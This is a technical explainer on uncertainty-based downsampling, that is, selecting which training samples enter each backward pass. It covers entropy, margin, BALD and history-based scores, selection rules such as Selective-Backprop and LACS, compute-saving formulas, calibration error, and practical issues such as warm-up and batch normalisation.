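# Uncertainty-based downsampling: choosing which training samples a model learns from at each update

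## What is uncertainty-based downsampling, and what could it save?

Uncertainty-based downsampling is a way of training a machine-learning model that concentrates computation on the samples the model is still unsure about. A sample is one item of training data, such as a photograph with the label "cat". At each update, the training program runs the model on a batch of samples, scores how unsure the model is about each prediction, and updates the model using only the samples with high scores. The technique belongs to a family of methods called online batch selection or selective backpropagation. Many methods in this family instead select samples by the size of the model's error, which is related to uncertainty but distinct from it, so results for one may not hold for the other.

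Uncertainty-based downsampling aims to avoid wasting computation on samples the model has already learnt. Ordinary training uses as much computation on a sample the model learnt long ago as on one it still gets wrong. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2018) argues that most of the computation in training goes to samples the model already handles well. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (Jiang, Wong and colleagues, 2019) shows photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, on which the model's error stays low throughout training. Data scraped from the web makes the problem worse because it over-represents common kinds of object, which a model learns quickly. Skipping such samples could save computation, but how much depends on which part of the training step it removes.

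### One training step

A neural network turns an input into a prediction through a series of layers, and adjustable numbers called parameters determine what each layer does. For a classifier, the prediction is a list of probabilities, one per label. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which measures how badly a prediction fits the true label. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and large when the probability is near zero.

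Datasets are too big to process whole before every adjustment, so training works on minibatches, random groups of perhaps a hundred samples. One run through the whole dataset is an epoch. Each step begins with the forward pass: the computer sends the samples through the layers, obtains the predicted probabilities and compares them with the labels to get the losses. Along the way it stores the output of every layer (the activations). The backward pass then uses those activations to work from the last layer to the first and compute the gradient, which tells how much the loss would change for a small change in each parameter. Last comes the update, which moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

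w(t+1) = w(t) − η · Σ ∇L_i(w(t)), summed over the samples i in the minibatch,

where w(t) stands for the parameters at step t, L_i for the loss on sample i, ∇ for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Under uniform sampling, the ordinary practice, the minibatch comes from a random shuffle of the dataset and every sample in it contributes to the sum.

Selection happens after the forward pass, when the predictions are available, and before the backward pass, which takes more compute. The program scores every sample in a candidate batch, keeps a fraction k of them (the kept fraction), and sums the gradient over only those samples. *Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the same scheme for language models, drawing a random candidate batch, scoring each sample's quality, and using a smaller batch for the update.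 Some versions select samples randomly instead of applying a cut-off. In *Carpe Diem, Seize the Samples Uncertain "At the Moment"* (2019), for example, a sample's predictive uncertainty determines its probability of entering the next minibatch.

A dropped sample stays in the dataset and can be scored again in the next epoch. This matters because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the loss on a sample can rise again when the model doesn't train on it for several epochs.

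Dataset pruning, by contrast, usually scores the data once, before training starts, and permanently discards the rejected samples. It may use the same score as downsampling. *Entropy-Based Data Selection for Language Models* (Li, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, to filter data before fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). *CAPSkip* (Choi, 2026) describes an intermediate group of methods, which use scores stored in earlier epochs to decide which samples to drop before each forward pass. These methods save both the forward and backward passes on a dropped sample, but rely on an older score.

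The word "downsampling" has two other established uses. In work on unbalanced data, it means discarding part of an over-represented class, such as most of the scans of healthy patients in a medical dataset, so that the rare class carries more weight. Samples are discarded based on their label, not the model's uncertainty. In image processing, it means lowering the resolution. A procedure can combine sample selection with lower resolution. MosaicML's *Selective Backprop*, the documentation for a software tool that selects samples by loss, describes an option to shrink the images during scoring so that scoring takes less compute.

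### Uncertainty and loss are different scores

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the labels. For predicted probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, it is

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c, summed over the labels c.

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has an equal share. With natural logarithms, the maximum for three labels is about 1.10 nats. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) notes that the calculation uses only the prediction. Entropy is therefore a label-free score, while loss is label-aware because it also needs the true label. Three cases show how much the two scores can differ.

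| Predicted probabilities | Correct label | Entropy (nats) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | first | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | second | 0.11 | 4.61 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | first | 1.08 | 0.92 |

The top two rows have the same entropy because the model made the same prediction, but their losses differ by a factor of more than two hundred. If the update has room for only one of these samples, selection by loss keeps the middle row, where the model was confident but wrong. Selection by entropy keeps the bottom row, where the model was uncertain, even though its first choice was right.

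It is not clear which pick is better. The confident mistake may be the most instructive of the three samples if it is a real error, which the model's output alone would not reveal. But if somebody mislabelled the photograph, learning from it does harm. Loss does not distinguish the two cases, and selecting by entropy skips the sample in both. Selecting by entropy can also pick bad data. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) observe in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* that ambiguous labels can cause high uncertainty as well as high loss.

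Entropy is the average loss the model would have if the labels followed its own probabilities. For the prediction in the top two rows, that average is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 4.61 ≈ 0.11. If the three labels do occur 98, 1 and 1 per cent of the time among all inputs that receive this prediction, entropy equals the average loss over that group, and the two scores differ only on individual samples. If the model is overconfident, its average loss exceeds its entropy, so an entropy rule will tend to skip samples on which the model does worse than its probabilities imply.

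Some researchers use loss itself as a measure of uncertainty. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that loss is a good proxy for epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that more data could remove. Researchers want a proxy because an accurate estimate takes a lot of computation. It requires predictions from many versions of the model, and Monte Carlo dropout, which obtains them by rerunning one model with random parts switched off, can take hundreds of forward passes. A paper with "uncertainty" in its title may therefore still select or weight training data by loss, and its results are hard to interpret without knowing which score it used.

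### The possible saving per step

The same compute estimate applies to any score that a single forward pass produces. It relies on the rule of thumb that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Jiang and colleagues explain that, in image models, the forward pass performs one large calculation per layer, while the backward pass performs two. These two give the gradients with respect to the layer's parameters and input, and the backward pass uses the input gradient for the previous layer.

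According to a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, the backward-to-forward compute ratio is close to two to one for deep networks with large batches. The first layer's ratio is only one to one, because it has no earlier layer to pass gradients to. In networks with small batches and no heavy convolutional layers, the parameter update takes a noticeable share of the computation and can raise the overall ratio to three to one. The update takes the same amount of computation however many samples contribute to the gradient, so selecting fewer samples cannot reduce it.

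Take the forward pass as 1 unit and the backward pass as 2. Ordinary training then costs 3 units per sample. With selection, every candidate still needs its forward pass, but only the kept fraction k needs the backward pass, so the cost relative to ordinary training is

(1 + 2k) / 3.

Keeping a quarter of the candidates halves the compute needed for the step, and keeping 70 per cent reduces it to 80 per cent of the original. However few samples the rule keeps, the step still needs at least a third of the original compute for the scoring pass.

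This ideal figure assumes that the backward pass can reuse the activations from the scoring pass. The easiest implementation multiplies the losses of the dropped samples by zero, which saves no backward work, as Choi points out, because the computer still runs the backward pass over the whole batch. To save work, the program must gather the stored activations of the kept samples and process only those, which takes extra memory and some time. In Choi's timing, with a score based on gradient size, a step that kept 69 per cent of the samples took 0.835 of the ordinary time, compared with 0.79 from the formula.

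Many programs take a simpler route and send the kept samples through the model a second time. Both Jiang and colleagues' implementation and MosaicML's tool do this. Each kept sample then costs 3 units on top of the scoring, and the relative cost becomes

(1 + 3k) / 3.

| Design | k = 0.25 | k = 0.7 | Saves computation when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the scoring pass | 0.50 | 0.80 | k is below 1 |
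| Second forward pass for kept samples | 0.58 | 1.03 | k is below 2/3 |

At k = 0.7, the second design is slower than training without selection. MosaicML's practical advice is that throughput can improve only if at least a third of the samples are dropped, which is the same break-even point.

Because scoring sets the floor on compute, several methods try to reduce the compute it needs. In *Partial Forward Blocking* (2025), dropped samples go through only the first few layers. Jiang and colleagues also tried reusing old scores. Scoring the data only every third epoch lowers the scoring term from 1 to an average of 1/3, and total compute at k = 0.25 from 0.58 to 0.36. MosaicML's option to halve the height and width of the images leaves a quarter of the pixels. If the compute for the scoring pass falls in proportion, the break-even kept fraction rises from 0.67 to about 0.92.

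More elaborate uncertainty scores reduce the savings. If a score needs three forward passes per candidate, scoring alone takes as much compute as ordinary training, so this design cannot save anything, no matter what fraction of candidates is kept. Monte Carlo dropout with dozens of passes is therefore impractical unless it is replaced by an approximation that takes less compute. This is a strong practical reason to prefer entropy, which needs only one pass.

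All these figures are for a single step. An update from a quarter of the samples may well improve the model less than an update from all of them. If training at k = 0.25 with full reuse takes twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy, downsampling saves nothing.

### A larger candidate batch instead of a smaller update

The formulas above describe training on part of an ordinary minibatch. Much of the research instead keeps the update batch at its usual size b and enlarges the candidate batch to a size B. *Selective sampling for accelerating training of deep neural networks* (2019) tests this design with entropy, training on the 64 most uncertain of 640 samples. Mindermann and colleagues also keep one candidate in ten, but their score uses labels. It is the sample's loss minus its loss under a second model trained on separate data.

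In this design, selection increases the computation needed for every update. An ordinary update takes 3b units, while scoring B candidates and then training on b of them takes B + 3b. With ten candidates per kept sample, the ratio is 13/3, or about 4.3, so the method uses less computation only if it reaches the target in fewer than about 23 per cent of the usual number of updates. Dividing the second-pass formula, (1 + 3k)/3, by k converts it from per candidate to per kept sample, and at k = 0.1 this also gives about 4.3. At that ratio, a paper can truthfully report that selection halved the number of training steps even though the total computation more than doubled.

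Katharopoulos and Fleuret turn this into a test for when to switch selection on. They sample by an estimate of gradient size and reweight the kept samples, so that the small batch gives the same gradient on average as uniform sampling, but with less random variation. Let τ be the factor by which a uniform batch would have to grow to reduce the variation equally. Their method guarantees a speed-up only if B + 3b < 3τb, which for B = 10b means that τ must exceed 4.3. At that batch size, the speed-up is at most 2.3 times, reached when the small batch is as useful as the whole candidate batch but takes 13b units of compute instead of 30b. This limit applies to methods designed to reproduce the uniform gradient. A rule that deliberately favours some samples estimates a different gradient and could in principle do better or worse.

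Mindermann and colleagues defend the design by arguing that time is often scarcer than computation. Spreading ordinary training over more machines brings diminishing returns, but extra machines can score candidates in parallel with little loss. The team also estimates that low-precision arithmetic, which forward passes tolerate, can cut the time for a forward pass to about a tenth of that for a full forward and backward pass. Scoring ten candidates would then take about as long as one ordinary update, and the ratio would fall from 4.3 to 2. Unlike entropy, their score also requires training the second model and running it over the whole training set. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a comparison of efficient training methods, doesn't count those two steps because many training runs can share them.

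### Generalisation, calibration and ECE

A cheaper training run is useful only if the resulting model is still good, which depends on two separate properties. One is generalisation, or how well the model performs on new samples from the same source as the training data. It is formally defined as the expected loss over that source, and researchers estimate it by averaging the loss, or counting correct answers, on samples held out of training. Selecting samples deliberately gives up the random draw from the source that uniform sampling provides, so good progress on the selected samples is weak evidence of how the model will perform on new ones.

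A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A classifier's confidence is the highest probability in its prediction. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the standard condition that a share c of all predictions with confidence c must be correct. Of ten predictions at 0.7, seven should be right. The model is overconfident at that level if only four are right, and underconfident if nine are. The same model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence worse because it creates a false sense of security.

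The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|, summed over the bins m,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n the total. Pavlovic works through nine predictions with confidences 0.78, 0.64, 0.92, 0.58, 0.51, 0.85, 0.70, 0.63 and 0.83, of which the third, fifth and eighth are wrong. Five equal bins leave the lowest two empty.

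| Confidence bin | Predictions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.688 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

With weights of 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9, the ECE is 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model was wrong at a confidence of 0.92.

The ECE depends heavily on the bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give 0.176 if the one at exactly 0.70 goes into the lower of its two neighbouring bins, and 0.236 if it goes into the upper. Nine predictions are far too few for a real evaluation, but the choice of bins still matters with more data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) therefore uses a variant that chooses the number of bins from the data. Small differences in ECE between two training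 methods are doubtful unless the binning is the same and, preferably, the differences remain when the bins change.

A low ECE does not mean the model is accurate either. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is zero, though it never recognises a dog. If it also divides the remaining probability the same way each time, every picture has the same entropy, so uncertainty can't be used to choose between them.

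## How does a training step measure uncertainty and pick samples?

A selection method has two parts, a score for each candidate sample and a rule that chooses samples based on their scores. Published methods usually pair one score with one rule, although most scores would work with most rules. For example, a rule designed for loss becomes an uncertainty method if it uses entropy instead. When a method does well, it is often unclear whether the score or the rule made the difference.

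### Scores from a single prediction

The scores that need the least computation use only the probabilities from one forward pass. If p_max is the highest probability in a prediction and p_next the second highest, then

least confidence = 1 − p_max

margin = p_max − p_next

and predictive entropy is −Σ p_c · log p_c, as before. An uncertain sample has a high least-confidence score, a high entropy or a small margin. *Cartography Active Learning* (2021), a study of which texts are most worth labelling, includes both least confidence and entropy among the scores it compares. M S, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Data Dropout*, describe margin sampling as choosing samples near the decision boundary, where the model's preferred label changes.

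With two labels, all three scores rank samples in the same order, because each depends only on how far p_max is above one half. With three or more labels, the rankings can differ.

| Predicted probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.05 |

If the update can include only one of these samples, least confidence picks the top row, margin the middle row and entropy the bottom row. Margin uses only the two highest label probabilities, while entropy uses all of them.

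With many labels, entropy can be higher for a confident prediction than for an even split between two labels. Suppose a model with 1,000 labels gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 999. The entropy is 1.02 nats, compared with 0.69 for the even split, so a rule that picks the samples with the highest entropy would pick the confident prediction first. Some methods divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of labels, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't change the ranking.

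### Disagreement between several predictions

A photograph too blurred for anyone to classify and a clear photograph of an unfamiliar animal can produce the same predicted probabilities. More training would help the model classify only the animal, but no score computed from one prediction can distinguish the two cases. Comparing several predictions for the same sample sometimes distinguishes them. These predictions can come from an ensemble (a group of separately trained models) or from repeated passes through one model with Monte Carlo dropout.

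The standard measure of disagreement between such predictions is BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. *Differentially Private Active Learning* (2024) computes it as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

BALD = H(p̄) − (1/J) · Σ H(p_j), summed over the J predictions,

where p_j is the list of probabilities from member j and p̄ is the average of those lists. Two members and two labels are enough to show what the subtraction does.

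| Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so predictive entropy is always 0.69. In the top row, both members give the two labels equal probability, so BALD is zero. In the bottom row, each member gives all its probability to a different label, so at least one of them is wrong and more data could show which. BALD therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the average member entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The BALD estimate depends on how varied the members are. If all of them have learnt the same mistake, their predictions agree and BALD is zero.

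*Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (2018) notes that simpler scores, such as entropy, can also be computed from the averaged probabilities, so a method's name is not a reliable guide to the score it uses. For example, *Cartography Active Learning* describes BALD as disagreement between dropout passes but uses a maximum-entropy score with its ten passes. If that means the entropy of the average prediction, the score is the same in all three rows of the table and does not measure disagreement.

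The repeated passes also make BALD hard to justify for downsampling, unless the extra predictions come from somewhere else.

### Scores from prediction history

Training produces a series of predictions for each sample, roughly one per epoch, from slightly different versions of the model. In *Active Bias*, Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum (2017) use this series in place of an ensemble. They argue that after enough training at a low learning rate, these versions behave roughly like random draws from the range of models that fit the data, so the fluctuation in a sample's predictions over time approximates how much the members of an ensemble would disagree about it.

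Whenever a sample goes through the model for training, Active Bias stores the probability that the model gave to the true label. From the n stored values it computes their variance V and the score

u = √(V + V² / (n − 1)).

The second term under the root raises the score of samples with few records, whose variance is still poorly known. Stored values of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 give a score of about 0.30, while a sample whose values stay at 0.95 or at 0.05 scores zero. The method therefore gives low priority both to samples the model has learnt and to samples it never gets right, which may have wrong labels. The score is label-aware because it is calculated from the model's probability for the true label.

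The program then draws samples with probability proportional to u + ε, where the constant ε ensures that steady samples can still be drawn. In Chang and colleagues' implementation, ε is the average score over the dataset, so a sample with a score of zero has half the chance of an average one. A second version of Active Bias does not change how samples are drawn. It multiplies each sample's loss by u + ε, rescaled so that the weights average one. Every sample goes through the backward pass, so this version saves no computation per step.

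Chang and colleagues also propose a simpler score, m · (1 − m), where m is the average of the stored probabilities. This score is highest at m = 0.5, so a sample whose probability stays at exactly 0.5 gets the highest possible score even though its variance is zero. The score and the variance are still related. In logistic regression, a simple single-layer model, a small change in the parameters moves the prediction p by an amount proportional to p · (1 − p), so predictions near 0.5 also fluctuate the most. Chang and colleagues report that m · (1 − m) worked better than entropy in their experiments.

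Stored predictions go out of date, so the formula can keep marking a sample as uncertain long after the model has learnt it. Suppose the true label's probability alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 for ten epochs and then settles at 0.95. The standard deviation of the history is 0.30 after the first ten epochs. After ten more epochs at 0.95, it is 0.31, because the jump from the old values to the new one counts as variation. After forty steady epochs, it is still 0.22.

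*Carpe Diem, Seize the Samples Uncertain "At the Moment"* shows this happening on CIFAR-10. At 30 per cent of the way through training, Active Bias selected samples with higher losses than uniform sampling did. At 70 per cent, its batches contained a growing share of easy, low-loss samples. The paper describes Active Bias as using the entire history, but Chang and colleagues' own implementation reduces the problem by leaving out stored values unusually far from the sample's average. In the text-tagging experiments, it also uses only the latest five epochs.

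Recency Bias, the method that *Carpe Diem* proposes, uses a sliding window instead. It stores only the label the model ranked first in each of the last q predictions. If f_c is the share of those predictions that went to label c, and K is the number of labels, the score is

U = −Σ f_c · log f_c / log K, summed over the labels c.

With ten labels and a window of ten, six predictions of "cat" and four of "dog" give a score of 0.29, while ten predictions of "cat" give zero. In the example above, the old fluctuations would have left the window after ten steady epochs.

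The score doesn't use the true label, so a sample that the model always gets wrong in the same way counts as certain. It also ignores the predicted probabilities. If the model predicts "cat" every time with a probability of 0.51, the score is zero even though the entropy of each prediction is close to its two-label maximum. The window also limits the score when there are many labels, because ten predictions can include at most ten different labels. With 100 labels, U therefore cannot exceed log 10 / log 100, or 0.5.

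Methods that use history don't need a scoring pass, because they store values from forward passes that training performs anyway. But a sample gets a new record only when it enters a minibatch.

### Keeping a fixed number, or everything past a fixed line

The simplest rule is top-k, which keeps the k highest-scoring samples in the candidate batch. Mindermann and colleagues select samples this way, and also try four scores from active learning in place of their own. Top-k fixes the amount of computation in advance, but it keeps as many samples from a batch the model has completely learnt as from a batch of new material.

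Top-k scores each sample separately, so it can fill an update with near-copies of one uncertain image. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) describes this redundancy among the samples with the highest BALD scores. BatchBALD, a variant that scores a whole batch jointly, does not fully remove it. Mindermann and colleagues consider top-k nearly optimal when training on one sample has little effect on the scores of the others. They think this assumption is safer in downsampling than in active learning because a single gradient step barely changes the predictions. However, near-identical images would still contribute near-identical gradients to the same update.

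A fixed threshold lets the number of kept samples vary. Progressive Data Dropout keeps a sample for the backward pass if the probability of its true label is below a chosen value. M S and colleagues call this probability the model's confidence, but it carries the same information as the loss, which is its negative logarithm. Keeping samples with a probability below 0.7 is the same as keeping those with a loss above 0.36. A confident mistake therefore stays in training, whereas a threshold on p_max would drop it.

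As the model learns, more samples cross the threshold, so each update uses fewer samples without needing a schedule. The threshold is hard to set because few samples may ever reach it on a difficult task, and nearly all may reach it within a few epochs on an easy one.

Dangeti, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Explainability as a Training-Time Reliability Signal for Efficient ECG Classification*, add a second filter to this rule for heart recordings. For each sample that the threshold keeps, they compute a Grad-CAM map, which marks the parts of the recording that most influenced the prediction. They keep only samples with a high "focus score", aiming to separate useful difficulty from noise. The score is the average of the highest tenth of the map's values, after scaling the map to run from 0 to 1. It measures focus imperfectly, because a broad plateau scores close to 1 while a single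 spike much narrower than a tenth of the recording scores low.

### Random selection

A sharp cut-off excludes every sample on the wrong side, even if its score is almost the same as a kept sample's. Random selection gives every sample some chance of being picked and uses the score to raise or lower that chance.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, do this with loss. They sort all N training samples by their latest known loss, highest first, and give the sample at rank i a selection probability proportional to

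s^(−i/N).

The selection pressure s is the ratio of the highest-loss sample's chance of being drawn to the lowest-loss sample's chance. At s = 1, sampling is uniform. At s = 100, the 10% of samples with the highest losses receive 37% of the draws, and the top half receives 91%.

Recency Bias adapts this formula to its own score. Apart from rounding, the selection probability is proportional to s^U, so at s = 100 the cat-or-dog sample with U = 0.29 is almost four times as likely to enter a minibatch as a sample with U = 0. Because Recency Bias uses the value of the score instead of its rank, the selection probabilities even out as the predictions settle late in training. Loshchilov and Hutter's rule uses ranks, which are always evenly spaced, so it favours the top sample by the same factor even when all the losses are tiny. With 100 labels and a window of ten, the cap on U reduces the largest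 possible ratio between two samples at s = 100 from 100 to 10.

Selective-Backprop, the loss-based method of Jiang and colleagues, selects from fresh forward passes and needs no record for each sample. It works as follows:

1. Run a forward pass on the next candidates and compute their losses.
2. Compare each loss with the last R losses, and let F be the share of them that it equals or exceeds.
3. Keep the sample with probability F^β.
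4. Collect kept samples until they fill a normal minibatch, then run the backward pass and update the model.

The exponent β sets how selective the method is. With β = 2, a sample at the 90th percentile has an 81 per cent chance of entering the update and a sample at the median 25 per cent. While the losses change slowly, F is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average kept fraction is

k = 1 / (β + 1).

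For designs with a second forward pass, β must exceed 0.5 to hold the kept fraction below the break-even point of 2/3. A later Selective-Backprop run, reported in *LACS* (Choi, 2026), kept 72 per cent of samples overall, as the formula predicts. The run trained on everything for the first of its 50 epochs and then used β = 0.4.

The percentile makes the rule independent of the scale of the loss, so the same β works early and late in training. It also keeps the average fraction of samples selected constant as the model learns. Replacing the loss in step 2 with entropy would remove the need for labels.

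### LACS, a threshold that moves with the batch

Choi proposes a threshold that depends on the confidence of the whole candidate batch, so that both the cut-off and the number of kept samples can change. The method is LACS, for Label-Agnostic Confidence Selector, and its score is the maximum confidence c = p_max. For a batch of n samples, the cut-off is

T = τ · log( (1/n) · Σ exp(c_j / τ) ) + τ · log(1/ρ), summed over the samples j,

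and the program drops every sample whose confidence is T or higher. The setting τ is a positive number that determines how large a difference in confidence has to be to matter. The setting ρ lies between 0 and 1 and limits the share of the batch that one step can drop. Choi's image experiments use τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.7.

The exponential part of the formula is a kind of average that gives more weight to higher values. It always lies between the ordinary mean and the maximum, and a smaller τ moves it closer to the maximum. At τ = 0.2, four samples with a confidence of 0.5 give 0.50, while confidences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which have the same mean, give 0.61. The part with ρ adds a fixed margin, about 0.018 at the experimental settings.

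Rearranging the formula shows when LACS drops nothing. With c_max for the highest confidence in the batch, the condition is

Σ exp((c_j − c_max) / τ) > ρ · n.

Each term in the sum is 1 for a sample at the highest confidence and close to 0 for a sample far below it, so the sum is a soft count of the samples near the highest confidence. When this count is more than ρ times the batch size, the rule keeps every sample because none stands out enough to drop. If all samples have the same confidence, whether 0.3 or 0.99, the rule always keeps the whole batch.

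Choi illustrates the condition with two clusters. A share r of the samples has the higher confidence, and the rest lie lower by a gap Δ. The soft count, divided by n, is then

r + (1 − r) · exp(−Δ/τ).

LACS drops the entire upper cluster if the soft count divided by the batch size is ρ or less, and otherwise drops nothing. The table gives Choi's examples for a batch of 100 samples with τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.7, so LACS keeps every sample only if the soft count exceeds 70. The last two columns show how many samples a fixed quota and a fixed threshold would drop.

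| Confidence of the 100 samples | Soft count | LACS | Top 10 per cent | Above 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 0.95 | 100.0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 90 at 0.70, 10 at 0.71 | 83.7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 90 at 0.70, 10 at 0.75 | 43.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 at 0.70, 60 at 0.75 | 74.7 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| 40 at 0.70, 60 at 0.80 | 65.4 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 20 at 0.70, 80 at 0.90 | 80.4 | 0 | 10 | 80 |

When the upper cluster has 10 samples, widening the gap from 0.01 to 0.05 makes the training step drop all of them. With 60 samples in the upper cluster and the same 0.05 gap, the step keeps them all. The bottom row has the widest gap, but its upper cluster makes up more than 70 per cent of the batch, so no gap could be wide enough for the step to drop it.

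In real batches, a small difference in average confidence can have just as large an effect on how many samples are kept. In the last epoch of a CIFAR-10 run, two batches had average confidences of 0.940 and 0.941. LACS kept 62.5 per cent of the samples in one and all of those in the other.

During training on CIFAR-10, the fraction of samples kept started at 89 per cent, fell to 57 per cent around epoch 40 and rose to 98 per cent in epoch 50. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so once the model is sure of almost everything, most samples have confidence close to 1 and LACS stops dropping them. This is a drawback for downsampling because LACS skips almost no samples just when the model has learnt the most. Choi does not claim that it is best to stop dropping samples at this point.

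LACS keeps the same samples that top-k would keep under least confidence, if both keep the same number. Only its way of setting that number is new, and on one tabular dataset, keeping a tuned fixed fraction gave a lower error. Because LACS selects samples without using labels, it drops confident mistakes along with confident correct predictions.

### Warm-up

Uncertainty scores mean little at the start of training, when the model's predictions are close to random. Many methods therefore begin with a warm-up of uniform sampling. Chang and colleagues warn that without a warm-up, outliers near the initial decision boundary would receive extra weight and slow training. Recency Bias also uses the warm-up to collect its history, so the warm-up must last at least as long as the method's window. Both are ten epochs in the experiments.

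Warm-up can take up much of a run. Chang and colleagues wait until accuracy on held-out data begins to level off, which took 2 of 80 epochs on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, but 10 of 30 on CIFAR-10 and as many as 90 of 150 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A long warm-up limits how much compute the method can save. If a method keeps half of the candidates and reuses the scoring pass, each step takes two thirds of the ordinary compute. If it starts after 90 of 150 epochs, the whole run takes 87 per cent.

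LACS has no warm-up in the CIFAR-10 run and starts dropping samples in the first epoch. Loshchilov and Hutter set every initial loss to infinity, so samples the model has not yet seen rank first.

### Stale scores

A stored score comes from an earlier version of the model and can become outdated. A sample with a low score can keep that score even after the model has begun to forget it, because the sample rarely enters a minibatch and so rarely gets a new score. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore recompute losses periodically. On MNIST, their method sped up training for the whole run with recomputation, but only for the first ten epochs without it. Recomputing losses for the full dataset every second epoch adds about 20 per cent overhead to training, compared with about 5 per cent for sorting and sampling alone.

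Jiang and colleagues reuse losses from up to two epochs earlier and report little effect on final accuracy. They also tried predicting the current losses from past ones, with a weighted average and with a statistical model called a Gaussian process. Neither did better than reusing the old values.

Choi had less success with stored confidences in LACS. In a test with five runs, LACS kept 71 per cent of the samples with fresh scores, 65 per cent with stored scores and 84 per cent with a running average of past scores. Stored scores reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, the running average had no clear effect on accuracy, and neither made training faster. With a moving threshold, old scores affect how many samples the program keeps as well as which ones. That might explain why old scores do less harm in Selective-Backprop, which keeps a steady fraction, but the two studies also differ in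 score and schedule, and neither tests the explanation.

### Easing off towards the end

A model that trains mostly on a selected part of the data can overfit to it, meaning that it fits those samples closely but does worse on new ones. Several methods therefore select less strongly as training goes on. Loshchilov and Hutter lower the selection pressure s exponentially from epoch to epoch. Recency Bias does the same, lowering s from 100 to 10 by halfway through training and to 1 by the end, when sampling is uniform.

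*Carpe Diem* compares this schedule with a constant s of 100. On CIFAR-100, the constant s gave a lower training loss (0.18 against 0.22) but a higher test error (28.2 per cent against 27.1), which is consistent with overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the test errors were nearly equal. Decaying s seems to matter more on the harder dataset, though the comparison covers only two datasets with three runs each.

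A more abrupt option is to train on all the data at the end. M S and colleagues do this for the last epoch, which they compare to a student's revision before an exam, and Dangeti and colleagues copy the step. InfoBatch, a loss-based method that Choi uses for comparison, trains on everything for the final eighth of the run. A short final phase can correct little if the learning rate is already close to zero, as it is in many schedules, because the updates then barely change the parameters.

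### Batch normalisation

In many image models, dropping one sample changes the gradients of the others, contrary to what the description so far assumes. This happens because the models use batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts each activation's mean over the minibatch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose an activation has the values 1, 1, 1 and 5 for four samples. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation 1.73, so the layer turns the 5 into 1.73. If the program drops two of the samples with value 1 and sends the remaining two through again, the mean becomes 3 and the standard deviation 2, so the layer turns the 5 into 1.

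The kept samples therefore get different activations and gradients than they would have had in the full batch. A scoring pass in training mode can cause a further problem, because it also changes the running averages of means and variances that batch normalisation keeps for use after training.

Layer normalisation and group normalisation avoid this because they compute the mean and standard deviation within each sample. In networks with these layers, Choi found that skipping the dropped samples gave the same gradient as giving them zero weight in the full batch, up to rounding error. With batch normalisation, the two gradients differed, but Jiang and colleagues report that Selective-Backprop still works alongside it.

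Other random parts of training can also cause a mismatch between a sample's score and its update. If the program sends kept samples through the model twice, once to score them and once to train on them, dropout switches off different parts of the model each time. Random cropping or flipping may also mean that the model learns from a slightly different version of the image than the one it scored.

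## How does this differ from active learning?

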